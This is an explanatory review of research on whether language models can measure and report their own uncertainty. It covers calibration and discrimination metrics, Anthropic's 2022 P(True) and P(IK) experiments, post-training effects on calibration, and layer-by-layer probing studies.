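# Can a language model that represents its own uncertainty test what it knows against reality?

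## What the claim says and how its parts are measured

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one). It answers a question by producing one token after another, and it produces false answers as fluently as true ones. But some quantities inside these models, and in the probabilities they output, partly predict whether an answer is right. Any such quantity is an *uncertainty signal*.

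One hypothesis builds a good deal on this finding. It holds that as models get deeper they come to know what they know, and that this self-knowledge brings with it the ability to test beliefs against reality. A belief, in this usage, is no more than an answer that the model tends to give, together with the probability it puts on that answer. The hypothesis needs five things to be true:

1. The model carries an uncertainty signal.
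2. The signal is available to the rest of the model's computation, and not only to a researcher who inspects the internals.
3. The model can report the signal, in words or as a number.
4. The model acts on the signal, for instance by declining to answer or by looking something up.
5. An external check, meaning a test whose result does not come from the model, then corrects the belief.

No single work seems to argue for the whole chain, but several cover parts of it. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* argues that a chatbot which invents a name is making its best guess while knowing that the guess is probably wrong. That claim concerns only the uncertainty signal. A forum post, *Why do LLMs hallucinate*, proposes training models to use their internal uncertainty when they answer. The closest research paper is *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive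 Training?* (2026), which studies models trained on synthetic reasoning problems. When two given steps of a problem contradicted each other, the model's predictions spread almost evenly over the possible answers, and the paper treats this learned uncertainty as the foundation of self-verification. But a model can detect such a contradiction without any contact with the world.

Researchers have mostly studied the steps one at a time. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) lists separate lines of work on whether models express well-calibrated uncertainty, what researchers can extract from their hidden states, and whether models can report their own activation patterns. In their review *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), Liu, Gani and colleagues found no agreed definition of the ability that these lines of work are all supposed to study.

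Each step needs its own test because one can hold while the next fails. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) followed a small model of classical Chinese through seven points in its training. An internal measure of its factual knowledge, a ratio based on how poorly the model predicts a text, rose steadily from 1.21 to 1.50. The rate at which the model used words of doubt on unfamiliar material varied between about 2% and 8%, with no upward trend. The tracking set held only three items, so the result is more an illustration of the gap than a measurement of it. Similarly, a model can have a signal of its uncertainty but fail to act on it, which *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) calls "monitoring without control", borrowing from the psychologists Nelson and Narens.

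### Layers, activations and the two meanings of depth

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that share a similar design but each have their own learned numbers, or parameters. The model first turns each token of the text into a long list of numbers. Each layer moves information between positions in the text, updates the lists, and passes them to the next layer. The numbers at any point in the stack are the model's *activations*. After the last layer, a final operation converts the list at the latest position into *next-token probabilities*, which give the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, given all the tokens so far. The model uses these probabilities to pick its next token.

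Researchers can therefore look for an uncertainty signal in the final probabilities or in the activations that lead to them. For activations, they usually train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some property, such as whether the model's answer was right. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. If the probe succeeds on text outside its training data, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to extract. The model's later layers still may not use that information, because the probe learned its weights from the researchers' labels and the model may have no matching weights.

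"Depth" means two different things in this literature. *Layer depth* is where in a network someone reads a signal, as a percentage of all its layers, so layer 20 of 40 is at 50%. *Model scale* is the size of the whole network, in parameters or in number of layers. People confuse the two because larger models usually have more layers. The hypothesis is about model scale. Knowing that a signal peaks halfway through one network is not enough to determine whether a larger network would have a better one.

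### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Suppose a model attaches a confidence to each of its answers. *Calibration* is how closely that confidence matches how often the answers are right. If the model is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. *Discrimination* is how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Confidence assigned at random scores about 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1. The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking forecasts, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better.

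Suppose two models each answer 100 questions. Model A gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 54 right, then gives the other 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 right. Model B gives all 100 answers at 78% confidence and gets 78 right. Both models are 78% accurate and perfectly calibrated.

Only A's confidence helps decide which answers to trust. Pairing each of its 78 right answers with each of its 22 wrong ones makes 1,716 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 864 pairs and ties in 708. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (864 + 354) / 1,716, or about 0.71. For B, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50. A's squared errors total 15.0 over 100 answers, so its Brier score is 0.150, compared with 0.172 for B.

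A user who accepts only A's 90% answers cuts the error rate from 22% to 10% but loses 24 right answers. A user of B has no such choice. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulates how large this loss can be. The simulated model is well calibrated, is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5%, it must withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it drops below 5% only when the AUROC is 0.95 or higher. The published values that Yona and colleagues collected for realistic factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. So a report that a model is "well calibrated" doesn't tell us much about whether it can pick out its own mistakes.

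The Brier score can also mislead anyone comparing small models with large ones. Suppose Model C assigns 90% confidence to every answer and gets 90 out of 100 right.

| Model | Right answers | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 0.71 | 0.150 |
| B | 78 | 0.50 | 0.172 |
| C | 90 | 0.50 | 0.090 |

C has by far the best Brier score because it knows more, but it cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A Brier score that improves with model scale could therefore come entirely from added knowledge, and the hypothesis requires more than that. Psychologists met the same problem when they compared people of different ability. As Liu and colleagues explain, they estimate how well a person's confidence separates right from wrong answers (meta-d′) and divide it by how well the person does the task itself (d′). A ratio of 1 means that confidence captures all the information the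 person had for the task, and a lower ratio means that it captures only some of it. Some researchers have adapted the ratio to language models, but it needs constrained answer formats or an outside judgment of correctness, and it does not extend easily to free text.

### Missing knowledge and open continuations

In free text, even a low probability is hard to interpret. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. In the first, a model writes "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of Finland" and assigns only 5% to "Finland". The lake is in Sweden, and the low probability is a warning of the error. In the second, the model writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes" and assigns 5% to "lakes". There may be no error here, since the other 95% may be spread over "landscapes", "cities" and other words that would fit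 just as well.

Uncertainty from missing knowledge is *epistemic*, after the Greek word for knowledge. Uncertainty that arises because several continuations are acceptable is *aleatoric*, after the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice. The boundary depends on what one is able to find out, as Nguyen-Hien, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) argue in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*. A coin toss counts as aleatoric until somebody knows the full physical state of the coin, after which the result is partly predictable. They therefore define epistemic uncertainty as whatever uncertainty an available experiment can reduce, and they measure it with Shannon entropy:

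H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when all the probability is on one option and 1 bit when it is split evenly between two. The expected value of an experiment is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it. A model that splits its probability evenly between Sweden and Norway can expect to gain one bit from checking an atlas. The model may also be uncertain how to finish "Sweden has beautiful", but an atlas would not resolve that uncertainty.

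Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that most research on language models measures only the total of the two uncertainties. Ahdritz and colleagues tried to separate them in ordinary prose, which has no answer key, so they used a larger model as a stand-in for one. They ran a small model, LLaMA 7B (seven billion parameters), and a larger one from the same family, with 30 or 65 billion, on Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended. They then selected tokens where the small model's entropy lay in a narrow band, for example between 2 and 3 bits, which is roughly an even choice among four to eight tokens. If the large model's entropy at the same token was close to zero, they counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic, meaning that it came from missing knowledge. If the large model was about as unsure as the small one, they put the token in the other class. In a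 passage on Robert Oppenheimer, the small model was unsure whether the first name of his doctoral supervisor, Max Born, was "Max", "Arnold" or "Albert", while the larger model was much surer.

A linear probe on the small model's activations, with no access to the large model, told the two classes of token apart with an AUROC of 0.94 for the 7B and 30B pair, compared with 0.54 for a simple threshold on the small model's entropy. Without further training, the Wikipedia probe scored 0.82 on computer code and 0.88 on posts from question-and-answer forums, so it had learned more than patterns specific to encyclopedia prose. Scores were lower for a pair of smaller models from another family, Pythia, at 0.86 on Wikipedia and 0.68 on European Parliament proceedings. Activations from the middle layers generally worked best.

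These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy because the team had left out the borderline tokens. When they put them back, accuracy for the 7B and 65B pair fell from the high 80s to about 75%. They also judged that the probes still missed too many epistemic tokens in realistic text for practical use. A more serious problem is that the labels record whether a larger model is confident, and a larger model can be confident and wrong, or ignorant of something knowable. The probes show that a small model's activations contain information about which gaps in its knowledge a better-informed model would fill. Later work supports this. In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) looked for uncertainty as a linear concept inside models that nobody had trained to represent it, and concluded that such models learn more than one type.

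Ahdritz and colleagues also ran a test without a probe, which bears on whether the signal is available to the model's own computation. They placed one of the model's candidate completions in the text, repeated the original prompt after it, and measured how much the model copied the completion. They expected a model to copy more when it lacks a fact than when many continuations are acceptable. With LLaMA 7B, the test separated the two classes of token with an AUROC of about 0.70, compared with roughly 0.55 for entropy alone. It failed with Pythia models, apparently because they tend to repeat any text in the prompt.

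In a toy version of the test, the team trained a small transformer on invented questions, some with fixed answers and some with answers drawn afresh each time. When the model did not know a fixed answer, it adopted whatever answer the prompt supplied, correct or not. If larger models behave the same way, a model that registers its own ignorance will be as easy to mislead as to correct.

### Where the signal comes from

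The most serious difficulty for the hypothesis is that a model computes its uncertainty signal from the same learned associations as its answer. If the training text repeats a mistake many times, the repetition raises the probability of the wrong answer and also shapes the activations that a probe reads and that any report of confidence would have to draw on. The answer and the signal can then both be wrong, which produces a confident error. The overlap cannot be total, because AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.85 would then be impossible, but where it exists, further introspection does not help. *Autolearn* (2026), which describes a method for having a model question itself about new material before learning it, acknowledges that a model with systematically wrong beliefs will validate errors consistent with them.

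Yona and colleagues make a useful distinction between expressing uncertainty faithfully and being right. A model can be faithful by matching its words to its internal state, which requires nothing outside the model, but it is right only if what it says matches the world.

Outside evidence could close that gap if the model retrieves it, but the decision to retrieve it may depend on the same faulty signal. A model that assigns 99% probability to a wrong answer and 1% to the right one has an entropy of about 0.08 bits. By its own estimate, that is the most information it could expect to gain from looking up the answer.

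## Asking a model whether its own answer is true: Anthropic's 2022 experiments

Researchers can use a probe to extract an estimate from a model's activations, but this doesn't show that the model can produce the estimate itself. In July 2022, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They asked models to judge whether their own answers were true, then trained them to predict which questions they would get right. Larger models did better at both, which makes the paper early evidence for the hypothesis.

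The four models had 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, so the findings about size concern model scale, not layer depth. Nearly all the experiments used *base models*, which are trained only to predict text and not further trained as assistants. Some of the tests were multiple-choice, including BIG Bench, a large collaborative collection of tasks, and MMLU, a set of exam-style questions. The others required the model to write its own answer and covered trivia (TriviaQA), the missing word in a story (Lambada), arithmetic, school word problems (GSM8k) and short computer programs (HumanEval and a set the team collected from GitHub).

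### Lettered options

For the multiple-choice tests, the team labelled the options (A), (B), (C) and so on, and took the probability the model gave each letter as its confidence in that option. In this format the largest models were well calibrated, even on LogiQA, a reasoning test they found difficult. Calibration was worse when the model had to write out its chosen option in full. A written answer can take many forms, unlike a letter, which is a single token. A model that is sure who the first US president was may still divide its probability among "Washington", "George Washington" and longer versions, so the probability of any one version doesn't measure its confidence that Washington is the answer.

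The team compared models by their *expected calibration error*. To calculate it, they sorted predictions by confidence into ten groups of equal size and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Larger models had lower error in almost all cases, and the error also fell when the prompt included five worked examples.

When the team replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both dropped sharply. Even the 52B model chose that option too rarely, and 20 worked examples didn't help. A model can choose among concrete options by comparing them with each other, but "none of the above" requires it to judge each one separately. The team then showed the model a single proposed answer and asked whether it was true or false. The 52B model was well calibrated on this task, apart from some overconfidence at the extremes.

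### P(True)

The true-or-false format also works for answers that the model has written itself. Kadavath and colleagues called the resulting estimate *P(True)* and obtained it in three steps:

1. The model reads a question and samples an answer at temperature 1. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before it picks a token, and a value of 1 leaves them unchanged.
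2. A new prompt repeats the question, presents the sampled answer as a "proposed answer", and offers the options (A) True and (B) False.
3. The probability that the model assigns to (A) is P(True).

A model's own answers are harder for it to judge than exam options, because its wrong answers are usually ones it found plausible, while a wrong exam option may look absurd to it. With only a short fixed prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to be near 50%, though it was still higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Adding twenty worked examples from the same task mainly improved calibration and improved the AUROC much less. The examples seem to have taught the models how to use the probability scale rather than how to recognise more of their errors.

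Discrimination improved more when the model was first shown several of its own attempts. For the question "Who was the third US president?", the prompt might list five sampled answers (James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson twice, John Adams and George Washington), followed by a question about whether "James Monroe" is correct. This helped considerably on trivia, arithmetic and missing words, but less on word problems and programs, where the answers are long. The list shows the model how consistent its answers are, which is useful when its wrong answers vary. But if the model makes the same mistake in all five samples, the list will appear to confirm it.

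In one test of how self-evaluation changes with model size, Kadavath and colleagues kept only the answers with P(True) above 50% and compared their accuracy with the accuracy of all answers. The filtered answers were right much more often, and the gap widened as models grew. The researchers took this to mean that verification improves faster than generation. They also warned that Brier scores hide the trend on hard tasks. The smallest models got almost every program wrong, so they could get an excellent Brier score by rejecting everything.

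Another experiment in the paper suggests that larger models judge their own answers better because they know more about the world, rather than because they know themselves better. When models of each size judged answers written by models of every other size, larger judges did better whoever had written the answer. For example, a model that knows more about presidents is better at marking anyone's answers about presidents. Kadavath and colleagues describe P(True) as a question about the world, and they point out that their models had no explicit way to tell their own text from text written by others.

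Not every uncertainty signal in the paper improved with scale. The team also sampled 200 answers per question and measured their entropy, on the theory that a model gives varied answers when it doesn't know. On the HumanEval programming problems, entropy became less informative as models grew, because larger models wrote many different programs that all worked.

### P(IK)

The second estimate, *P(IK)* (for "I know"), is the probability that the model knows the answer, which it estimates before proposing one. To produce this estimate, the team added a new output, called a value head, to the model. The model sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, and the team marked them against the answer key. If 20 were right, the question entered the training data 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". Unlike researchers who train a probe, the team then trained the whole model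 along with the value head to predict these labels. The team also tried having the model state its confidence in words, as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, but dropped the idea after early trials showed no major gains.

The labels record how often the model answers correctly, which is not always the same as knowledge. The researcher Owain Evans gave the team the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three times in four, so its P(IK) would be about 75%.

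On new trivia questions, the estimate was well calibrated and distinguished well between questions the model could answer and those it couldn't. The team then tested it on tasks the value head had not been trained on. The table below shows results for the 52B model after training on trivia alone and after training on four tasks (all those listed except GSM8k).

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
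|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia, the model discriminated surprisingly well on arithmetic, but its Brier score of 0.194 is poor for such a high AUROC, so the ranking transferred better than the probabilities did. The training failed to transfer to Lambada, where the model gave low scores to nearly every question. Its Brier score there, 0.431, is much worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by always giving 50%. Its estimates were too low on most unfamiliar tasks, but after training on four tasks they became too high on GSM8k.

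Larger models transferred better, with AUROCs on the unfamiliar tasks generally rising with model scale. But the model learned which questions it could answer from thousands of cases graded against an external answer key, and its calibration was worse on kinds of questions that training had not covered.

### Two models and the questions they disagree on

A high P(IK) might mean only that a question is easy. Almost any model can answer "What is the capital of France?", so a model could predict its success on such questions without any information about itself. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12B models of identical design. They trained model A on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and model B on one copy of it mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They then trained each model to predict P(IK) using its own right and wrong answers to trivia questions.

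The two models mostly got the same questions right and wrong, so the informative questions are those that only one of them answered correctly. The test set had 650 questions that only A answered correctly and 826 that only B did.

| Questions | A's average P(IK) | B's average P(IK) |
|---|---|---|
| Only A was right | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B was right | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave scores about six percentage points higher to the questions that it could answer itself. If both estimates measured a shared sense of difficulty, both models would have given higher scores to the easier set. P(IK) therefore contains some information about the particular model, though not much.

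Even this difference could arise without either model detecting anything about its own state. Each model had learned from marks on its own answers, so if A had done well on films and badly on sport, its value head could have learned that pattern as an outside observer would. To address this, the team ran a second experiment in which both models learned from the same marks, with each trained to predict A's successes and also B's. If a model still predicted itself better, the advantage must have come from what it contained before this training.

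| Starting model | AUROC, predicting A's successes | AUROC, predicting B's successes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8633 | 0.8460 |
| B | 0.8631 | 0.8717 |

B predicted itself better than A predicted it, but A had no such advantage. The team called the results "mixed but encouraging".

A researcher at OpenAI independently drafted a similar test that same month. Two models take a knowledge test, and for every question each model estimates how likely it is to be right and how likely the other is. A model counts as introspecting if it predicts its own successes better than it predicts the other model's, and better than the other model predicts its successes. The second comparison is important because some models may be easier to predict. The researcher doubted Anthropic's numbers because it seemed implausible that only one of two such similar models would learn to introspect. Perhaps the data contained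 an error, or both models were doing something other than introspection that was easier for model B.

Some arithmetic makes the asymmetry less strange. Suppose that starting from the model one wants to predict adds an amount *s* to the AUROC, and that starting from B adds an amount *g* whichever model is the target. Then:

s − g = 0.8633 − 0.8631 = 0.0002

s + g = 0.8717 − 0.8460 = 0.0257

Both *s* and *g* are about 0.013. On this reading, each model has a slight advantage in predicting itself, but A's doesn't show because B is the better predictor in general. Four numbers are too few to test this idea, and the table has no error bars. Still, we don't have to conclude from the results that B had an ability that A lacked.

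*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. The paper concludes that the predictor's strength matters more than whether it is judging its own answers, and that models have little privileged knowledge of their own correctness.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, also found a small self-advantage. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using activations recorded while either that model or another one read the question. Their three main models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Over whole test sets, another model's activations usually worked about as well as the model's own. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe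 that detected one model's success would mostly predict the other's too.

Ashuach and colleagues also looked only at questions on which the models disagreed, as Kadavath and colleagues had done. On these questions, a model's own activations predicted whether it was correct better than another model's activations did. This held for all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets, but a model's own activations had no advantage in mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of a mathematical problem lies in its structure, which any model can detect, while success on a factual question depends on what a particular model has memorised.

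The factual advantage is statistically reliable but tiny. In an analysis that added a 32B model to the comparison, it was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC for the three smaller models, averaged over layers. Together with the percentages that Ashuach and colleagues published beside them, these differences imply that a model's own probe scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the disputed questions, little better than guessing. So another model could supply most of the information that predicts a model's success. The 32B model had a similarly small advantage on two of the three factual datasets and none on the third, so the advantage shows no sign of growing with model size.

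### Documents and hints

In the 2022 paper, the closest thing to a check against reality was adding outside information to the prompt. The 52B model gave a P(IK) of 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013. When the team put the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, even though the value head had been trained only on questions without articles.

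The effect held on average across TriviaQA, whose questions come with relevant Wikipedia pages. Short articles raised P(IK) more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

The team also added hints to the GSM8k word problems. Good hints were worked solutions, cut off at various points, and P(IK) generally rose as the model saw more of the solution. Bad hints were the model's own solutions that had reached a wrong answer. They produced lower scores than good hints but still partly misled the model. Hints from a different problem lowered the score, as they should.

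These results show that the estimate for a given question changes with the evidence supplied, usually in the right direction. But P(IK) predicts whether the model will answer correctly given the text in its context, and it could rise because the model recognises that the text contains an answer, without judging whether that answer is true. Because the Wikipedia articles were reliable, it is hard to tell whether the model was making that judgment. The bad hints are a better test of this, and the model did less well with them. The researchers also chose and supplied every document, so the experiment does not show whether a model with a P(IK) of 18% would look for one itself.

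### What further training does to calibration

The models that people use have had *post-training*, which turns a base model into an assistant. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses. Developers then commonly apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes the model more likely to give responses that score well on a measure of human preference.

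Kadavath and colleagues tested one RLHF model and found it badly overconfident. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. At that setting, a choice between two options at 95% and 5% becomes roughly 76% and 24%. The correction doesn't change which option is more likely, and with two options it also doesn't change how the questions rank by confidence. So in that model, RLHF had mostly made the probabilities too extreme. The researchers cautioned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that changing the temperature couldn't correct.

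A team at Apple has since offered an explanation of why base models are calibrated in the first place. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, studied open questions, where the many wordings of an answer had been an obstacle in 2022. They sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. The model's confidence is the probability of its most likely group:

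confidence(x) = maxₖ Σ p(z | x), summing over every response z that belongs to group k

Here x is the question and p(z | x) is the probability that the model writes z in reply. By this measure, base models were well calibrated on nearly all the trivia and mathematics tests when they answered directly.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain calibration through the training objective. A base model learns by lowering its *loss*, a penalty that grows as it assigns less probability to the text that actually comes next. If a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, it could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from its most probable answer in all such cases. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They also assume, with partial theoretical support, that training finds such adjustments whenever they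 are easy to learn. To make them, the model must predict how its own answers will be distributed before it writes one, but it doesn't have to identify the correct answer.

The theory predicts that a model will be miscalibrated when it reasons step by step, because it can't foresee where the reasoning will end. Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were indeed miscalibrated, but they were unexpectedly underconfident. On GSM8k, their most common answer was almost always right, even though it often made up only a modest share of the samples.

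Nakkiran and colleagues also qualify the 2022 claim about model scale. Across base models that answered directly, they found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Small models in 2022 may have had trouble with the lettered format itself, but that is a guess. Good calibration in a large base model is weak evidence that self-knowledge emerges with size, since the ordinary training objective can also make a small model well calibrated.

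The same theory gives no reason to expect calibration after training that rewards preferred answers. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and the one with supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated. The third was much less well calibrated. It had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) documents a related change during RLHF. The entropy of the response's first token falls steadily as the model concentrates its probability on fewer openings.

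A higher temperature may not always be enough to undo this. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3 models that had already gone through reinforcement learning gave an average AUROC of 0.879 and a calibration error of 0.034. With DPO the AUROC was 0.785. Calibration error, the usual summary measure, also fell for the DPO models, but only because their accuracy had risen, and their confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The supervised fine-tuning also depended on outside information, because for trivia and word problems the researchers trained each model only on its own reasoning attempts that had reached the correct answer.

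Post-training also affects how a model judges its own answers. The base models of 2022 saw a proposed answer with no indication of who had written it, but a chat format marks which text came from the user and which from the model. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. Since the answer is the same, the extra confidence can't come from evidence about whether it is true.

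## Where in a network the uncertainty signal appears, and whether size strengthens it

The 2022 experiments compared models of different sizes but took every estimate from the end of the network, so they do not show at which layer the information first appears. To find out, researchers keep a model fixed and train a separate probe on each layer's activations.

### Probing one layer at a time

Cohen and colleagues probed nine models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Their method has four steps:

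1. The model answers the questions in a training set, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong.
2. They record the activations at the end of every layer just before the model answers.
3. For each layer i, they fit a linear probe with weights uᵢ and a constant bᵢ. It predicts that the model will get question x wrong if uᵢ · hᵢ(x) + bᵢ is above zero, where hᵢ(x) stands for the layer's activations and the dot for their weighted sum.
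4. They test each probe on new questions from the same dataset.

A model with 32 layers gets 32 probes, one for each layer, for each of the 16 datasets, which cover trivia, science, mathematics, common sense and programming. In Mistral 7B, average probe accuracy peaked at layer 17 of 32 and declined gradually in earlier and later layers. The best layers in the other models were also between half and three quarters of the way through the network.

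The rise in the first half means that the information has become easier to extract, since every layer works from the same question and the model receives no new evidence. To predict whether it will recall a politician's religion, for example, a model must first combine the tokens of the name and identify the person. The usual explanation for the later decline is that the last layers reshape the activations to select the next token. The information may still be there in a form that a weighted sum can't pick out, so the peak shows only where a probe can read the signal best.

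Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, claim a more exact location. They studied five instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and their method needs only 50 questions with known right and wrong answers. They append each answer to its question, record the activations at the last token, and scale them to length 1. The "correctness direction" is then

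d = average over questions of [ h(question, right answer) − average h(question, wrong answer) ]

They choose between new answers by taking the dot product of d with each answer's activations and picking the answer with the highest product. Like P(True), this method scores a proposed answer. Cohen and colleagues instead predict success before there is an answer, as P(IK) does.

Subtracting the activations for wrong answers was essential. Subtracting the activations for a question with no answer instead mostly captured whether some answer was present. With that version, Gemma 2B answered 27.6% of questions correctly on ARC-Challenge, a science test with four options, where guessing would score about 25%. With the contrast between right and wrong answers, it reached 66.5%.

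The best layers were at 56% to 70% of depth in all five models, and Armstrong and colleagues call this location universal. But the shallowest depth they tested was nominally 60%, which in the smallest model meant layer 9 of 16, or 56%. Their results also locate the peak only roughly. The table gives the percentage of ARC-Challenge questions answered correctly at five of the tested depths.

| Model | 60% | 70% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
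|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 44.2 | 40.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 38.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 53.0 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 48.6 | 49.0 |
| Gemma 2B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 | 65.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 62.8 | 82.5 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 68.8 |
| Llama 8B | 55.6 | 53.4 | 49.6 | 50.9 | 50.4 |

Only Qwen 7B has a pronounced peak in accuracy, and Gemma's accuracy hardly changes with depth. For Llama 1B, the team used a separate set of validation questions to select the layer at 60% depth, but the layer at 75% scored nine points higher in the full comparison. For both Llama models, the selected layer was at or next to the shallow end of the tested range, so an even shallower layer might work better. Cohen and colleagues tested every layer and found the best ones in roughly the same region, so "the middle or somewhat later" is a fair summary, but it is too strong to call the pattern universal.

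The signal is also fairly weak. When Armstrong and colleagues scored about 2,000 question-and-answer pairs with Qwen 1.5B, the direction separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability of the answer's text. The direction did not help with answers that a model had written freely. On trivia questions, choosing the highest-scoring of five generated answers gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for taking the model's most probable answer and 46.7% for perfect selection. The researchers attribute this to the difference in format between the short answers used to find the direction and the longer ones the model wrote.

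Both teams found that the signal differs between kinds of question. The directions that Armstrong and colleagues extracted from science questions and from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, were nearly perpendicular in three of the five models. Using the science direction on a sentence-completion test gave worse results than ignoring it. Most of the probes that Cohen and colleagues trained on one dataset did little better than chance on another, although probes trained on different sets of mathematics problems worked fairly well on each other's problems. These results fit poorly with the idea that a model knows what it knows, because a later layer that needed a general measure of confidence would have to combine several signals and weigh them differently for each subject.

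### Tracing the signal to its source

If the signal is easiest to read in the middle layers, the first half of the network might produce the answer and a separate mechanism might then assess it. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, tested for such a mechanism in eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They trained P(IK) probes on the last layer without changing the models, then traced what the probes' output depended on. The tracing compares three runs of the same question:

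1. In the clean run, the model reads the question normally, for example "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?"
2. In the corrupted run, the researchers replace the input for the tokens of the name with zeros, so the model can't tell whom the question is about.
3. In the restored run, they corrupt the name again but put back the clean activations at one layer and one position.

A location matters for answering if restoring it brings back the probability of the right answer, and for the uncertainty signal if restoring it brings back the probe's confidence. If answering and the uncertainty signal share a mechanism, both measures should recover in the same proportion, so restoring a location that recovers half of the lost probability should also recover half of the lost confidence.

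Teplica and colleagues found that answers and confidence depended largely on the same locations. An exception was questions that contain their own answer, such as "What is the owner of Google Street View?" Restoring the token "Google" raised the probe's confidence but lowered the probability of the right answer below its level in the corrupted run.

Restoring a name also restores anything that depends on it, including any separate confidence mechanism, so the tracing alone can't rule out such a mechanism. The team therefore also ran an ablation test, which leaves the question intact and replaces the output of individual parts of the network with zeros. Accuracy and confidence again responded largely to the same changes. The researchers conclude that, at least when a model is recalling facts, its confidence comes mainly from the process that answers the question.

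On this account, the middle layers don't contain a stage that checks a finished answer, so adding layers would not in itself give the model a separate check. However, the tracing analysis excluded an important case, questions on which the model was confidently wrong, because the model had given no correct answer that a restoration could recover.

### Larger models

Cohen and colleagues also compared models of different sizes and concluded that scale makes no reliable difference. For each model and dataset, they published the accuracy of the best layer's probe. Averaging those figures over the 16 datasets gives:

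| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.674 |
| Llama 3B | 0.680 |
| Llama 8B | 0.687 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.725 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.689 |
| Mistral 7B, "I don't know" tuning | 0.673 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.702 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.723 |
| Qwen3 14B, instruction-tuned | 0.720 |

Among the base Llama models, an eightfold increase in size raised probe accuracy by little more than one percentage point, and the 1B model's probes beat the 8B model's on 10 of the 16 datasets. Accuracy, unlike AUROC, also depends on how many of its answers each model got right, so small differences between models are hard to interpret.

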